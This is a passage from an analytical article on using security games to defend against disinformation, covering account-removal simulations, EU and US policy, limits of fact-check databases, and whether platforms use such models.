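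Most of the other groups were advocating for causes such as a ceasefire, peace or internet access for Gaza. A platform that removed all 11 would have silenced many people who were campaigning openly.

Toxic language didn't indicate which groups were misleading either. The group with the most toxic language had no misleading posts in the sample, while the group around the fact-checking organisation had five and used less toxic language than ordinary users.

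Elmas and colleagues then simulated removing accounts. The 178 coordinated accounts had retweeted the misleading posts 237 times. Removing the nine most active would have eliminated 18.6% of the retweets, and removing the top 30 would have eliminated 37.1%. The benefit levels off because only 31 accounts had retweeted more than one of the posts, so removing any of the others eliminates a single retweet, or 0.4% of the total.

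This ranking requires knowing which posts are misleading. Without that knowledge, a platform might remove the accounts that most often retweeted any of the 191 widely shared posts. In the simulation, this eliminated far fewer misleading retweets than removing the known spreaders, and it fully suppressed none of the 12 posts, whereas removing the known spreaders fully suppressed five. A defender with a small team could therefore gain more from an hour of checking claims than from an hour of finding more coordinated accounts.

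Even the better result probably overstates how many people the removals would protect. One of the misleading posts falsely reported that a hostage had been found alive. The group that amplified it made 44 of the post's 691 retweets, so removing the entire group would have left 94% of them. The operators in the simulation also cannot open new accounts, which cost about ten cents each to verify on X.

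### What defenders have left

The cuts at the FBI and CISA were part of a wider retreat in the United States. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April 2025. That year, Meta also replaced its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users, but kept paying fact-checkers in other countries.

In 2025, by contrast, the EU's EEAS launched a centre to turn its analysis into faster responses, and expanded its monitoring and early warning. The EU has also imposed sanctions on more than 200 people and organisations for manipulating information, including the Social Design Agency, which researchers have linked to Matryoshka. Sanctions are meant to reduce the attacker's budget by freezing assets and cutting off services, but they don't protect any particular channel.

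Defenders are also losing access to data. Cinus and colleagues collected Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, which Meta has since shut down. The EEAS says that most large platforms restrict the data needed to judge how much manipulation they carry. A monitoring team could have enough staff to cover a channel but lack the data to see what is happening there.

The games fix the defender's budget before play starts, but attackers can try to reduce it. HIIG's *Defending Europe's disinformation researchers* (2025) describes a defamation case in France, smear campaigns in Poland and government pressure on research institutions in Latvia and Hungary. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* reports that Russian operations copy the language and format of fact-checks to make their own stories look credible. Real fact-checkers then have to spend time on the imitations, and readers may trust genuine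 corrections less, which would also lower q.

### A game fitted to real cases

*Analyzing the dynamics of disinformation and fact-checking in the Russian-Ukrainian war* (2025) tries to build a game from real cases. It uses 925 fact-checks from February 2022 to August 2023 in EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's public database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. It classifies both sides' tactics, builds a table of payoffs from the cases, and works out the best responses.

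Any such table can misrepresent how often attackers use each channel, because the database contains only stories that fact-checkers noticed and chose to answer. In the two-channel game at equilibrium, the attacker uses the larger channel 40% of the time and the guard catches 60% of those attacks, so caught attacks on that channel make up 24% of all rounds. The attacker uses the smaller channel 60% of the time and the guard catches 40% of those attacks, which also comes to 24%. The two channels would therefore appear equally often in a database of caught attacks, even though the attacker uses the smaller one more.

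A fact-check also records what the false story was and why it was wrong, but not how many people believed it or how many changed their minds after reading the correction. A payoff table needs both numbers, so anyone building one from this database has to get them elsewhere or assume them. The game is about tactics, so a monitoring team can't use it to choose which channels to watch.

### If defenders disagree about what is false

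A defender has to decide which stories are false before trying to minimise their spread, and people often disagree about that. Half of the 12 misleading posts in the Israel-Hamas study were about who was responsible for an explosion at a hospital in Gaza, and independent investigators still disagree about the answer.

A platform can judge behaviour instead of truth, for example by removing a network of fake accounts without ruling on what they said. But platforms also disagree about which behaviour to act against. Mannocci and colleagues note that Facebook introduced a separate category in 2021 for networks of mostly genuine users who organise to cause harm, while TikTok's 2023 definition covers networks that mislead people. They add that harmless and malicious groups use the same techniques.

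A defender could instead act only when a deceptive network spreads a claim that independent checkers agree is false. This makes wrongful removals less likely, but it leaves contested stories alone, and those may matter most in a close election. The games can work with any of these rules, because each rule only changes how much harm a channel carries, but they can't help a defender choose one.

The objection is most serious for filtering, because a defender who wrongly publishes a counter-message still leaves the original post up, and its author can reply.

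### If attackers do not optimise

Real attackers often seem careless. Matryoshka's operators wrote hardly any of their posts about the German elections in German, and the EEAS says that attackers who use AI tools often aim to produce a constant stream of content rather than to reach a particular audience. Attackers like these probably don't calculate equilibrium probabilities.

The minimax strategy doesn't depend on attackers behaving as the model predicts. Guarding the larger channel 60% of the time and the smaller one 40% holds the average harm to 24 whatever the attacker does. But a defender who knows the attacker's habits can do better. If an attacker uses the larger channel 70% of the time out of habit, always guarding that channel cuts the average harm to 12.

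If the defender is wrong about the habit and the attacker adapts, the fixed guard loses 40, so it is the better choice only if the defender is more than 57% sure that the attacker won't change. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) develops this approach. The defender estimates the probability of each attacker action, allowing for different degrees of rationality, and chooses the plan with the best expected result.

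Careless attackers are thus a reason to consider other strategies, but the minimax guarantee still holds against them. Errors in the figures for the audiences or for q weaken the guarantee, and the evidence above suggests that those figures are the less reliable part of the model.

### Have these games been used?

No platform, election authority or fact-checking organisation appears to have said publicly that it uses one of these games to decide which channels to protect, though a platform could be using a similar method without announcing it. Wilder and Vorobeychik tested their game on advertising data, and most tests of the influence-blocking games have used synthetic or small social networks.

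Police at Los Angeles airport used security games in practice, but their problem was easier than a disinformation defender's. They knew where all the terminals and entrances were, and they controlled their own patrols. A disinformation defender may not know all the channels, and often needs a platform's cooperation to act on the ones it knows.

The closest thing to these models in current policy is probably the deterrence plan that the EEAS published in March 2026. It divides an operation into stages, from funding and buying accounts to spreading the content, and lists measures that could raise the attacker's costs at each stage. The reasoning is strategic, since the aim is to make manipulation no longer worth the expense. But the plan doesn't assign payoffs, calculate an equilibrium or randomise anything.
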